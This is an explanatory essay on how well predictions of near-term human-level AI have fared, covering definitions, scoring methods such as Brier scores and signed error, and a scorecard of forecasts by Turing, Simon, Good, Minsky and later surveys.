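# The track record of predictions that human-level AI is near

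## What is a short-horizon prediction of human-level AI, and how can it be scored?

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that can do the whole range of human work about as well as people do. Researchers have predicted its arrival since the field began in the 1950s, and company executives, survey respondents and professional forecasters have since made predictions too. A short-horizon prediction is a claim that human-level AI is likely soon, which means within about 20 years in the older literature and often within five in recent statements.

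People who plan around predictions that human-level AI is near want to know how often such predictions come true. Hits and misses are hard to count because forecasters mean different things by "human-level" and most of the deadlines have not passed.

### What the forecasts are about

The most precise definitions in wide use come from a series of surveys of AI researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), their term for human-level AI. By their definition, HLMI exists once "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to exclude roles where being human is itself the qualification, such as jury service, and to judge what is feasible rather than what employers have adopted, so HLMI could exist before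 anyone lost a job to it.

The same survey also asked about full automation of labour, when engineers could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. Much of this gap may come from the wording of the questions, since occupations consist of tasks and one would expect the two milestones to fall close together. Specialists also confuse capability with deployment. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe full automation as requiring both, although the survey instructed respondents to disregard economic deployment.

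Older sources use HLMI more loosely. In a 2014 survey, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it to mean a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI timelines in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made this definition specific enough to check. The machine must match the median-skilled paid worker in 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. A machine could pass that test years before it satisfied the survey definition, since it could still be extremely expensive and unable to do 5% of occupations.

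Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an even looser term. Broadly, it means AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, but each organisation defines it differently. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hanna and Bender (2025) quote this phrase in *The Myth of AGI*, where they argue that the term has no precise meaning. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0 to 100% using the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists give to people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) compares a system with a sample of people on ten mental faculties, so a system can beat the human median on nine of them and fall short on the tenth.

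Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society on roughly the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whatever mix of skills it has. A forecaster could without contradiction expect AGI in 2030 and transformative AI in 2050, if they expect firms and governments to be slow to adopt the technology.

### One system, two verdicts

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the company's president and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia spoke of AGI as having arrived, without naming a test. Whether they were right depends on the definition used. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who holds that language models became general once people could ask them for an open-ended range of things. By that standard Astra is AGI, and so were the models of 2023. Astra plainly falls short of the survey definition of HLMI, because "every task"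 includes wiring a new house, one of the jobs in the 2023 survey, and Astra works only through a computer.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a more systematic version of the exercise. The paper used sources from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on a ladder of capability levels, a psychological profile or the efficiency of learning new skills. The result under the economic definition was inconclusive because there was too little evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so another rater might reach different verdicts on some definitions, but it is hard to see how any rater could reach the same verdict on all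 of them.

At the end of 2026, AI can do much more than it could when most of these definitions were written. Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that solves the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026), and AGI Society notes that they ran on an internal model more capable than Astra. AI has improved more gradually at ordinary office work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. It found that models' success rate on text-based tasks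 that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The study included only tasks that a language model could attempt, which leaves out most manual work, and its figures predate Astra.

Reliability over long stretches is the obvious weakness. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay from a Chinese business news site, puts Astra's span of independent work at 12 hours for a 50% success rate and 70 minutes for an 80% success rate. It also describes a small AI-managed shop in San Francisco that fell behind on rent, granted leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months.

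People who agree entirely about what Astra can do may still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define AGI by different criteria. The researcher Joscha Bach, whom Musser also interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system should learn from far less material than a person reads, so no score on office tasks will satisfy him. The continuing dispute therefore doesn't seem to prove that AGI has not arrived, though the essay argues that it does because a real arrival would end the dispute.

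### Dates, medians and spreads

Forecasts also differ in how much they commit the forecaster to, and the barest give only a date. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether anyone will be able to grade that prediction, points out that it comes with no definition. The omission is odd because the report grades its own predictions fairly strictly. It counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and it required predictions with several conditions to meet all of them. A bare date also hides the forecaster's confidence, since "AGI 2027" might express near-certainty or a hunch slightly better than a coin toss.

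A median arrival date is the year by which a forecaster gives human-level AI a 50% chance of having arrived. Lee compares "AGI 2027" with the median from LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments). LEAP asked when AI would surpass top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the human cost, and the median answer was 2050. That means only that the panel considers arrival after 2050 as likely as arrival before it, though it is often misread as a prediction that AGI will come in 2050. Forecasters with the same median can still disagree about the near-term odds that matter to planners. For example, one may see a 2% chance of arrival before 2030 and another a 25% chance.

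A full spread of probabilities removes that ambiguity by giving a chance for every year. Few people can write one down directly, so Grace and colleagues collected three points from each respondent. Half gave the years by which they would put the chance at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The researchers then fitted a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, to each person's three points and averaged the curves. If F(t) is the averaged probability that HLMI has arrived by year t, the median arrival date is the year at which F(t) = 0.5. Both steps involve judgement, as *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) stresses, and different choices can shift the result. The curve still gives far more information than the median alone. For example, the same pooled forecast that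 gives a 50% chance by 2047 gives a 10% chance by 2027.

The wording of a forecast matters as much as the arithmetic. At one point in 2026, the pooled forecast on the public forecasting platform Metaculus put the first "weakly general" AI system at September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. For a more demanding version of general AI, the central date was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. Some forecasts also carry conditions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that by some point in 2027 an AI researcher will be so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. If governments imposed a long pause, the forecast would no longer apply and could not fairly be scored as wrong.

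### Marking the answers

Hit-or-miss grading, the simplest method, records only whether the event happened by the stated date. Most popular scorecards use it because it doesn't require probabilities. However, it ignores how far off a forecast was, so one that comes true three months late counts the same as one that is wrong by half a century.

Signed error measures how far off a prediction was and in which direction. It is the actual date minus the predicted date, so a positive number means the prediction was too early and a negative number means it was too late. In 2023, Grace and colleagues' respondents gave even odds that AI would solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, or by around 2050. OpenAI published its computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, so the signed error was about −24 years. If the event has not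 happened yet, only a lower limit on the error is known. As of December 2026, a prediction of human-level AI by 2020 was at least six years too early, and the final error may be much larger.

The Brier score is the usual measure for forecasts that state a probability. It is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Because the difference is squared, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

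Human-level AI did not arrive by the end of 2025. Suppose forecaster A had given it a 60% chance of arriving by then, B had given it 5% and C had given it 10%.

| Forecaster | Stated chance | Brier score | Brier score had it come |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| B | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| C | 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

A's score is 144 times B's, but the evidence against A is much weaker than that gap suggests. The likelihood ratio measures how far the outcome should move an observer who is deciding between A's view of the world and B's. It is the probability B gave to what happened, 95%, divided by the probability A gave, 40%, which is about 2.4. An observer who began with even odds between them should now favour B by 2.4 to 1, or about 70%. One who had good reason to trust A four times as much as B should still favour A, by about 1.7 to 1. Had human-level AI arrived in 2025,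 the ratio would have been 0.60 to 0.05, a factor of 12 in A's favour. A year without human-level AI is therefore only mild evidence against people who expected it that year, much weaker than the evidence its arrival would provide against people who had all but ruled it out.

The outcome in 2025 did not refute C's forecast, because events with a 10% chance fail to happen nine times in ten. It also barely distinguishes C's forecast from B's, since C gave the actual outcome 90% and B gave it 95%.

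Telling them apart requires checking calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur. About one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen. Checking this takes at least dozens of resolved forecasts, but human-level AI will arrive only once. Forecasts of it "by 2023", "by 2024" and "by 2025" are not three independent tests, because a single delay can make all three wrong. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

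### Predictions not yet due

Whatever scoring rule is used, the success rate on a scorecard of AI predictions also depends on which forecasts have reached their deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public tally of prominent claims, had settled five of its 11 forecasts by September 2026 and found one hit, a success rate of 20%. That rate leaves out the six forecasts that were still open. If all six come true, the rate will be 64%, and if none does, it will be 9%.

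Suppose that in 2020 three people predict human-level AI for 2024, 2030 and 2060. By the end of 2026, only the 2024 prediction has been settled, and it was wrong. A tally of settled predictions therefore gives a 100% failure rate, entirely from excessive optimism. The tally would be the same whether the technology was five years away or five hundred. If human-level AI then arrives in 2031, the signed errors (arrival year minus predicted year) are +7, +1 and −29 years. The 2060 prediction, which had looked prudent for a decade, was the furthest off.

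Short-horizon predictions are the first to fail, because a long-horizon prediction can't fail until its date passes or human-level AI arrives earlier than predicted. Until human-level AI arrives, every settled prediction of its date must be one that was too early. The number of failed predictions is therefore some evidence of how many people made short-horizon predictions, but little evidence of how far away human-level AI is. Each failure still carries some information, and a long run of them adds up, provided one also counts the probability that more cautious forecasters gave to each year passing without human-level AI.

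### Milestones as a substitute

The natural way around this problem is to score forecasters on milestones, which are specific, checkable achievements such as a benchmark score or an olympiad gold medal. Many of these forecasts can already be scored because their dates have passed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most of them underestimated its pace. Milestone forecasts can be shown to be too early or too late, but until human-level AI arrives, forecasts of its date can only be shown to be too early.

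Skill at predicting benchmark results may not carry over to predicting human-level AI, partly because of problems with the benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release and that test questions leak into training data. Scores can also depend heavily on the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of exploring unfamiliar environments, Astra got 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but no proof of AGI, and expected Astra to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks. The benchmark's makers also warn that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

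A deeper difficulty is that HLMI requires every task, so its date depends on the last task machines master, while most milestones are tasks they master early. Muehlhauser made a similar point in 2016, noting that a machine would probably be vastly superhuman at many occupations by the time it reached human level at the last one. A forecaster could predict milestones in mathematics and coding years too late and still be right about HLMI, if some other skill takes much longer to automate. Milestones are more closely tied to definitions that require only most work, or only AI research, so a record of predicting milestones too late should count for more under those definitions.

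### Forecasts too vague to judge

Predictions from decades ago can be hard to score even though their dates have passed. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examines forecasts of ten years or more in many fields, including a newly commissioned study of several hundred, and concludes that little can be learned from them. The most common obstacle was vagueness. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check. But a 1964 forecast predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear whether a program that passes IQ tests and does nothing else would qualify.

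Precise forecasts had other problems. Most didn't state probabilities, so a forecaster who was right half the time could have been badly overconfident or perfectly calibrated. Few included a baseline, such as an extrapolation of the existing trend, to show whether the question was hard. Nobody seems to have checked even the best-known exercises afterwards, so forecasters had little reason to be careful. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of expert political judgement avoided most of these problems and included questions up to 25 years ahead, but when he published it in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due.

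Open Philanthropy's one exception is that a vague forecast can still be plainly wrong if every reasonable reading of it is false. Some of the most famous early predictions about thinking machines may be wrong in this way.

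## What did the first AI researchers predict, and what happened?

Most of the famous early forecasts of thinking machines come from four people: the British mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and the American AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. Nearly all their predictions from 1950 to 1970 have reached their deadlines, so we can now check most of them. Later writers often shorten the predictions when quoting them, and the originals are sometimes milder. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) checked many of the originals and concluded that the hype of 1956 to 1973 was real but that people commonly exaggerate it.

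### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950) made the earliest and most precise of these predictions. He proposed a game in which an interrogator questions a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with about 10⁹ bits of storage (roughly 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling them apart correctly after five minutes.

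No computer could do that in 2000. Large language models very probably can now, but people disagree about which program managed it first, so the signed error is roughly +20 to +25 years. Ordinary home computers in 2000 had far more than 125 megabytes of storage, but the software didn't exist yet. The language models that play the game well today take up many times the storage that Turing allowed, so on a strict reading his prediction still hasn't come true.

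The standard was also far below human-level AI as later surveys define it, because a machine could meet it by fooling three interrogators in ten for five minutes. Turing's companion prediction was that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Many people would have contradicted such a claim in 2000, and judging by the argument over GPT-6 Astra, many still would.

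### Simon's forecasts of 1957 and 1960

On 14 November 1957, Simon gave a talk, written with his colleague Allen Newell, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. Another would discover and prove an important new theorem, and another would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Theories in psychology would largely take the form of computer programs.

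Only the chess prediction can be scored precisely. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so it took forty years instead of ten. The theorem prediction depends on what counts as important, but the Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 surely does, so the prediction was off by at most 59 years. The psychology prediction still hasn't come true. The music prediction depends on which critics judge it. By a generous standard, it had nearly come true before Simon made it, since he told his audience that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing and that a competent judge had found the result aesthetically interesting.

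The evidence behind these forecasts was thin, and Simon warned that examples of successful programs were "still very few". His list included programs that could tell the letter O from the letter A, find proofs of theorems, design small electric motors and play "a pretty fair game of checkers". Several others played chess only at a rudimentary level. One person who had read the articles on Simon and Newell's own chess program laughed at the forecast because "I knew too much about chess", according to a recollection on the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page.

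In the same talk, Simon said that the range of problems machines could handle would "in a visible future" match the range to which people had applied their minds. People often quote this line as a forecast of human-level AI. Muehlhauser infers from the ten-year predictions beside it that Simon expected highly general AI within a few decades. That seems a fair inference, but Simon gave no date for this forecast, so we can't measure how far off it was.

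In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Machines still can't do all of it, 46 years after his 1980 deadline. But the sentence comes from a discussion of which jobs people would keep. Simon expected these to include some unstructured problem-solving, some face-to-face services, and work in rough and irregular surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI.

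The doubt is only partly justified. Simon was applying the economic principle of comparative advantage, by which work goes to whoever gives up the least other work to do it. Suppose a machine does accounts ten times as fast as a person but digs only twice as fast, and there aren't enough machines for everything. More work then gets done if the machines do the accounts and people dig, even though the machines are better at both. The list of surviving jobs therefore doesn't weaken Simon's technical claim, which was wrong. But it does mean that he wasn't predicting HLMI as the surveys define it, which requires machines to do every task both better and more cheaply than people.

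### Good's receding date

Good published a series of forecasts over more than a decade and changed his mind during that time. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. Counting from December 1958, when he gave the lecture on which the paper is based, that means 1978, with a range from 1972 to 1988. He expected an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one, after which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology.

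Good's guess applied only if somebody built such a brain within 100 years, which he considered "odds on", meaning more likely than not. For example, a forecaster who gives a 60% chance of success within the century, with 1978 as the central date if it happens, gives only about a 30% chance of success by 1978.

In 1962 Good named 1978 again, apparently on the same estimate, and put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, meaning one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. This is a higher bar than human-level AI for intellectual work, but it leaves out manual work. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good moved the date to about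 1994, plus or minus ten years.

Over eight years, Good pushed his expected date back by 16 years. The remaining wait had grown from 16 years to 24, so he must have come to think the problem was harder than he first supposed. The revised date was still at least 32 years too early.

Good's predictions about design were much more accurate. In his 1965 paper, he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to rely on a very large artificial neural network, handle ordinary language with ease and learn partly by positive and negative reinforcement. Today's leading systems fit that description fairly well, although they don't use the miniature radio transmitters he suggested for connecting the artificial neurons. His example shows that a person can foresee roughly how a technology will work and still misjudge its arrival by decades.

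### Minsky and the *Life* quotation

Minsky's forecasts were vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". The word "may" makes this almost impossible to refute, though he died in 2016 without seeing it happen. In 1967 he was more definite, convinced that "within a generation" few "compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, this should have happened by 1997, and it didn't. Even if the AI of 2026 fits his description, as one could argue, he was off by about 29 years, and if it doesn't, he was off by more.

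Minsky denied making the prediction that people most often hold against him. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) quoted him as promising a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would reach genius level within months by teaching itself. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this a little wishful and said they would need 15 years.

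Minsky wrote a long rebuttal, according to the historian Pamela McCorduck, whom Muehlhauser cites. He later told an interviewer that the quotation was "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, called many of the article's quotations imaginary or completely out of context. He also said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach because they were changing computers throughout his visit, yet the article opens with the robot rolling down a corridor in front of him. Darrach misspelt the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey, with the right equipment, could work on the moon for months without a signal from Earth, but the historian Daniel Crevier noted that it could barely get down a straight corridor.

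Darrach may have quoted Minsky correctly even if he was a careless reporter, and Muehlhauser had no copy of the rebuttal to check. Minsky remembered thinking at the time that AI might take anything from four to 400 years, but the earliest record of him endorsing that view dates from 1981. His published 1967 prediction, which allowed a whole generation, is better evidence in his favour. A fair scorecard should count the "three to eight years" as the magazine's prediction and treat the "15 years" with the same suspicion, since Darrach reported both. Darrach also wrote that a chess program would probably "master the masters" within four or five years, which was about 22 years too early.

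### The scores

In the table, "at least" marks an error that is still growing.

| Forecast | Claim | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 | Signed error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Computer fools 30% of interrogators for five minutes | About 2000 | Missed, probably met in the 2020s | Roughly +20 to +25 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | World chess champion | 1967 | Met in 1997 | +30 |
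| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Important new theorem | 1967 | Met by 2026 at the latest | Up to +59 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Music that critics value | 1967 | Too vague to judge | None |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Psychological theories as programs | 1967 | Not met | At least +59 |
| Good, 1959 | Really useful artificial brain | About 1978 | Missed, arguably met in the 2020s | Over +40 |
| Simon, 1960 | Any work a man can do | 1980 | Not met | At least +46 |
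| Minsky, 1961 | Machines "may" surpass people | "Our lifetime" | Too hedged to judge | None |
| Good, 1962 | Intelligence explosion | 1978 | Not met | At least +48 |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not | 2000 | Not met | At least +26 |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | About 1997 | Missed, arguable now | +29 or more |
| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | About 1994 | Not met | At least +32 |
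| Darrach, 1970, quoting Minsky | Average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Not met, quotation disputed | At least +48 |

All the predicted dates were too early. Forecasts of human-level AI and beyond could only have erred in this direction, because no such machine exists yet. The 1957 predictions are better evidence of overoptimism, because chess, theorems and psychology could each have moved faster than Simon and Newell expected, and none did. Todd found that recent forecasts of milestones have mostly given dates that were too late.

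Other claims from the period can't be tested against a deadline because they didn't include one. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt claimed that people could build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line, according to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, but he seems not to have said when. The famous predictions are also not a fair sample of opinion, because most early AI papers contain no prediction about timing, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason than the enthusiasts to publish a date.

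### Cautious voices

A few people published doubts. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* that people and computers would first work in close partnership, though he thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of its functions. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do little militarily useful thinking on their own before 1980. That left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

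Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, probably had a higher reputation at the time than Simon or Minsky. In 1963 he expected heuristic programming, the search by rules of thumb that Simon favoured, to produce remarkable advances within ten or twenty years. But he thought that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He was not pessimistic about technology in general, and warned the same year that prophets are usually too conservative because they extend straight lines while science grows exponentially. In 1961 he had suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple function that anyone could describe. This describes modern neural networks well, though they run on digital chips.

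John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, told a 1961 panel that he was no expert on computers. When Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked "how long do we have to wait?"

The best-known cautious estimate came later than people tend to suppose. In 1977 John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI project, said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". Muehlhauser could find no earlier source for the line. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy had started the Stanford project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade, so his later caution looks like a response to the failures of the 1960s. His range, 1982 to 2477, is also too wide to be much of a forecast. Many of his colleagues were cautious by then too. Most of the computer scientists polled in 1972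 expected adult human-level AI to take more than 20 years.

### What Dreyfus got right

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial attack on the optimists in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for RAND. He criticized the standard method of the time, in which programmers wrote out facts and rules as symbols and had the computer search through combinations of them. Dreyfus argued that people sense which few features of a situation matter, tolerate ambiguity and see patterns as a whole, and that nobody could turn those skills into explicit rules. He concluded that programs that did well on small, tidy problems would stall on larger ones.

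Progress did stall. Danny Hillis, who first visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and found it in "explosive growth", recalled that within a few years the simple demonstrations had turned out to be no more than simple demonstrations, and the methods didn't seem to work on bigger problems. Muehlhauser had expected Dreyfus's report to be weak, but judged its criticisms of 1960s AI largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He admits that he had fifty years of hindsight, and McCorduck's history gave him a much less flattering impression of Dreyfus.

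Dreyfus's wider claims have fared worse. He often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when, as other passages make clear, he meant a computer running the kind of programs then in use. Those statements are literally wrong, since digital computers now translate, recognise faces and hold conversations. But what he seems to have meant has held up well, because computers learned to do these things from examples, without anyone writing out the rules. In a 1972 book Dreyfus also linked intelligence to having a body. Software with no body now does research mathematics, which counts against him, but machines are still weak at physical work and the question remains open. His argument that one method would fail also gave no basis for predicting when a better one would arrive.

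Other sceptics made poor arguments. The librarian Mortimer Taube claimed in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits what formal systems can prove, ruled out machine intelligence. Turing had already replied to that objection in 1950, pointing out that nobody had proved that the human mind is free of such limits.

### Why the optimists erred

Many of the first researchers thought chess held the key to intelligence. In a 1983 book, Edward Feigenbaum and McCorduck recalled the belief that anyone who grasped the essence of great chess would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior". There was already evidence against this, since some brilliant players are otherwise unexceptional and some brilliant people play badly. Deep Blue eventually beat the world champion largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing except play chess. Good had anticipated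 part of this problem in 1965, when he proposed shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game because a machine that beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap would win only "a hollow victory".

Faith in chess went with an older belief that reasoning is the highest form of human intelligence. In "Allen Newell", from *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck traces this belief to Aristotle and recalls that Newell and Simon's early programs seemed to confirm it. Proving theorems in logic turned out to be much easier to program than recognising a face, which any small child can do.

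The optimists also expected to find out quickly how people think. The field took its name at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. The workshop's proposal rested on a conjecture, quoted by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that people could in principle describe learning and every other part of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to imitate it. Nobody could describe everyday skills that exactly. Two researchers, Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, explained why in a passage quoted in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964). They wrote that people often don't know how they recognise a pattern because the basis is "too complex to be specified explicitly".

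They also underestimated the computing power they would need. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is about 2.9 million times faster than an IBM 704 but is still far too slow to run today's leading models.

Perhaps the most general mistake was to assume that success on a small problem would lead steadily to success on larger ones. Critics called this the "first-step fallacy". If a program must choose among ten options at each step, looking five steps ahead means checking 100,000 sequences, and looking ten steps ahead means checking ten billion. A program can therefore look impressive in a demonstration and be useless on larger problems.

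Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) concludes from Simon's talk that experts may be so excited by advances that they understate the difficulties, but that their overoptimism in 1957 doesn't prove that later optimism is unfounded. The causes of the error support this. One cause, the need to describe every skill explicitly, was a problem for hand-written rules and largely disappears when a system learns from data. Another, extrapolating from early successes, could mislead people about any method.

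### Was the boom of the 1980s about human-level AI?

In a common version of the history, researchers promised human-level AI in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, and failed both times. AI money in the 1980s went largely into expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from specialists to one narrow job. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

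In 1984, a panel at a leading AI conference in Austin, Texas, discussed whether the current AI boom would end badly. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years and who feared that expectations were too high. Drew McDermott, the moderator, wanted to prevent what he called an "AI Winter". According to *A History of AI*, he asked the audience to imagine that in five years the big strategic bets and all the startups had failed. He was worried about a commercial collapse, which could happen whether or not anyone had promised human-level AI.

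Published forecasts support the same conclusion. A collection examined by Muehlhauser contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. All three, two of them by Moravec, were based on trends in computer hardware and had little to do with expert systems. The collection is incomplete, so the count is only suggestive. Senior researchers were also playing down expert systems. In 1984, *Fortune* reported that Minsky and Roger Schank, another member of the panel, thought expert systems relied largely on 20-year-old programming techniques that had become practical because computing power was cheaper.

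In 1981, Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build "intelligent computers". A 1982 *Fortune* article opened by ranking genuine machine intelligence alongside the Industrial Revolution in importance, then spent most of its length on how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. The public may well have missed the difference between that ambition and what programs could do. The journalist Mitch Waldrop told the 1984 panel that people made "essentially no distinction" between AI and computers in general. *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"* (Jang, 2019) highlights his remark as still true 35 years later. Some outsiders probably believed in the 1980s that human-level AI was close, but few researchers seem to have put a date on it. The bust that followed is therefore evidence about overselling a narrow product and shouldn't count as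 a second failed forecast of human-level AI.

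## Do collections of past predictions show a consistent error?

Looking for patterns across as many published predictions as possible is a better test than examining a few famous ones. Armstrong and Sotala made the best-known attempt in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They concluded that experts' predictions look just like non-experts' and tend to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The comparison with non-experts turned out to depend on a spreadsheet error, but other parts of the study have held up better.

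### The 2012 database

Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, researchers for the Singularity Institute, had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities.

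Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a forecaster gave a year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving, Armstrong used that year. He took the midpoint of a range, and the median answer if the source was a group of experts. Some people had predicted a partial AI or a superhuman one, and he used their dates unadjusted because the two kinds were about equally common. The method is easy to repeat, but it can assign very different dates to predictions that mean nearly the same thing. "In about 100 years" becomes a date a century away, while "within 100 years" can become one 50 years away.

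Experts' predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and seven predictions fell after 2100. The most common range was 16 to 25 years after the forecaster was writing, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert (34%) and 13 of the other 33 (39%). Nearly two-thirds of all the predictions fell outside that range.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* had named this the Maes–Garreau law, partly after Pattie Maes of MIT. Maes had reportedly looked at people who predicted that they would upload their minds to computers, and found that each expected to do so at about age 70. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept her data.

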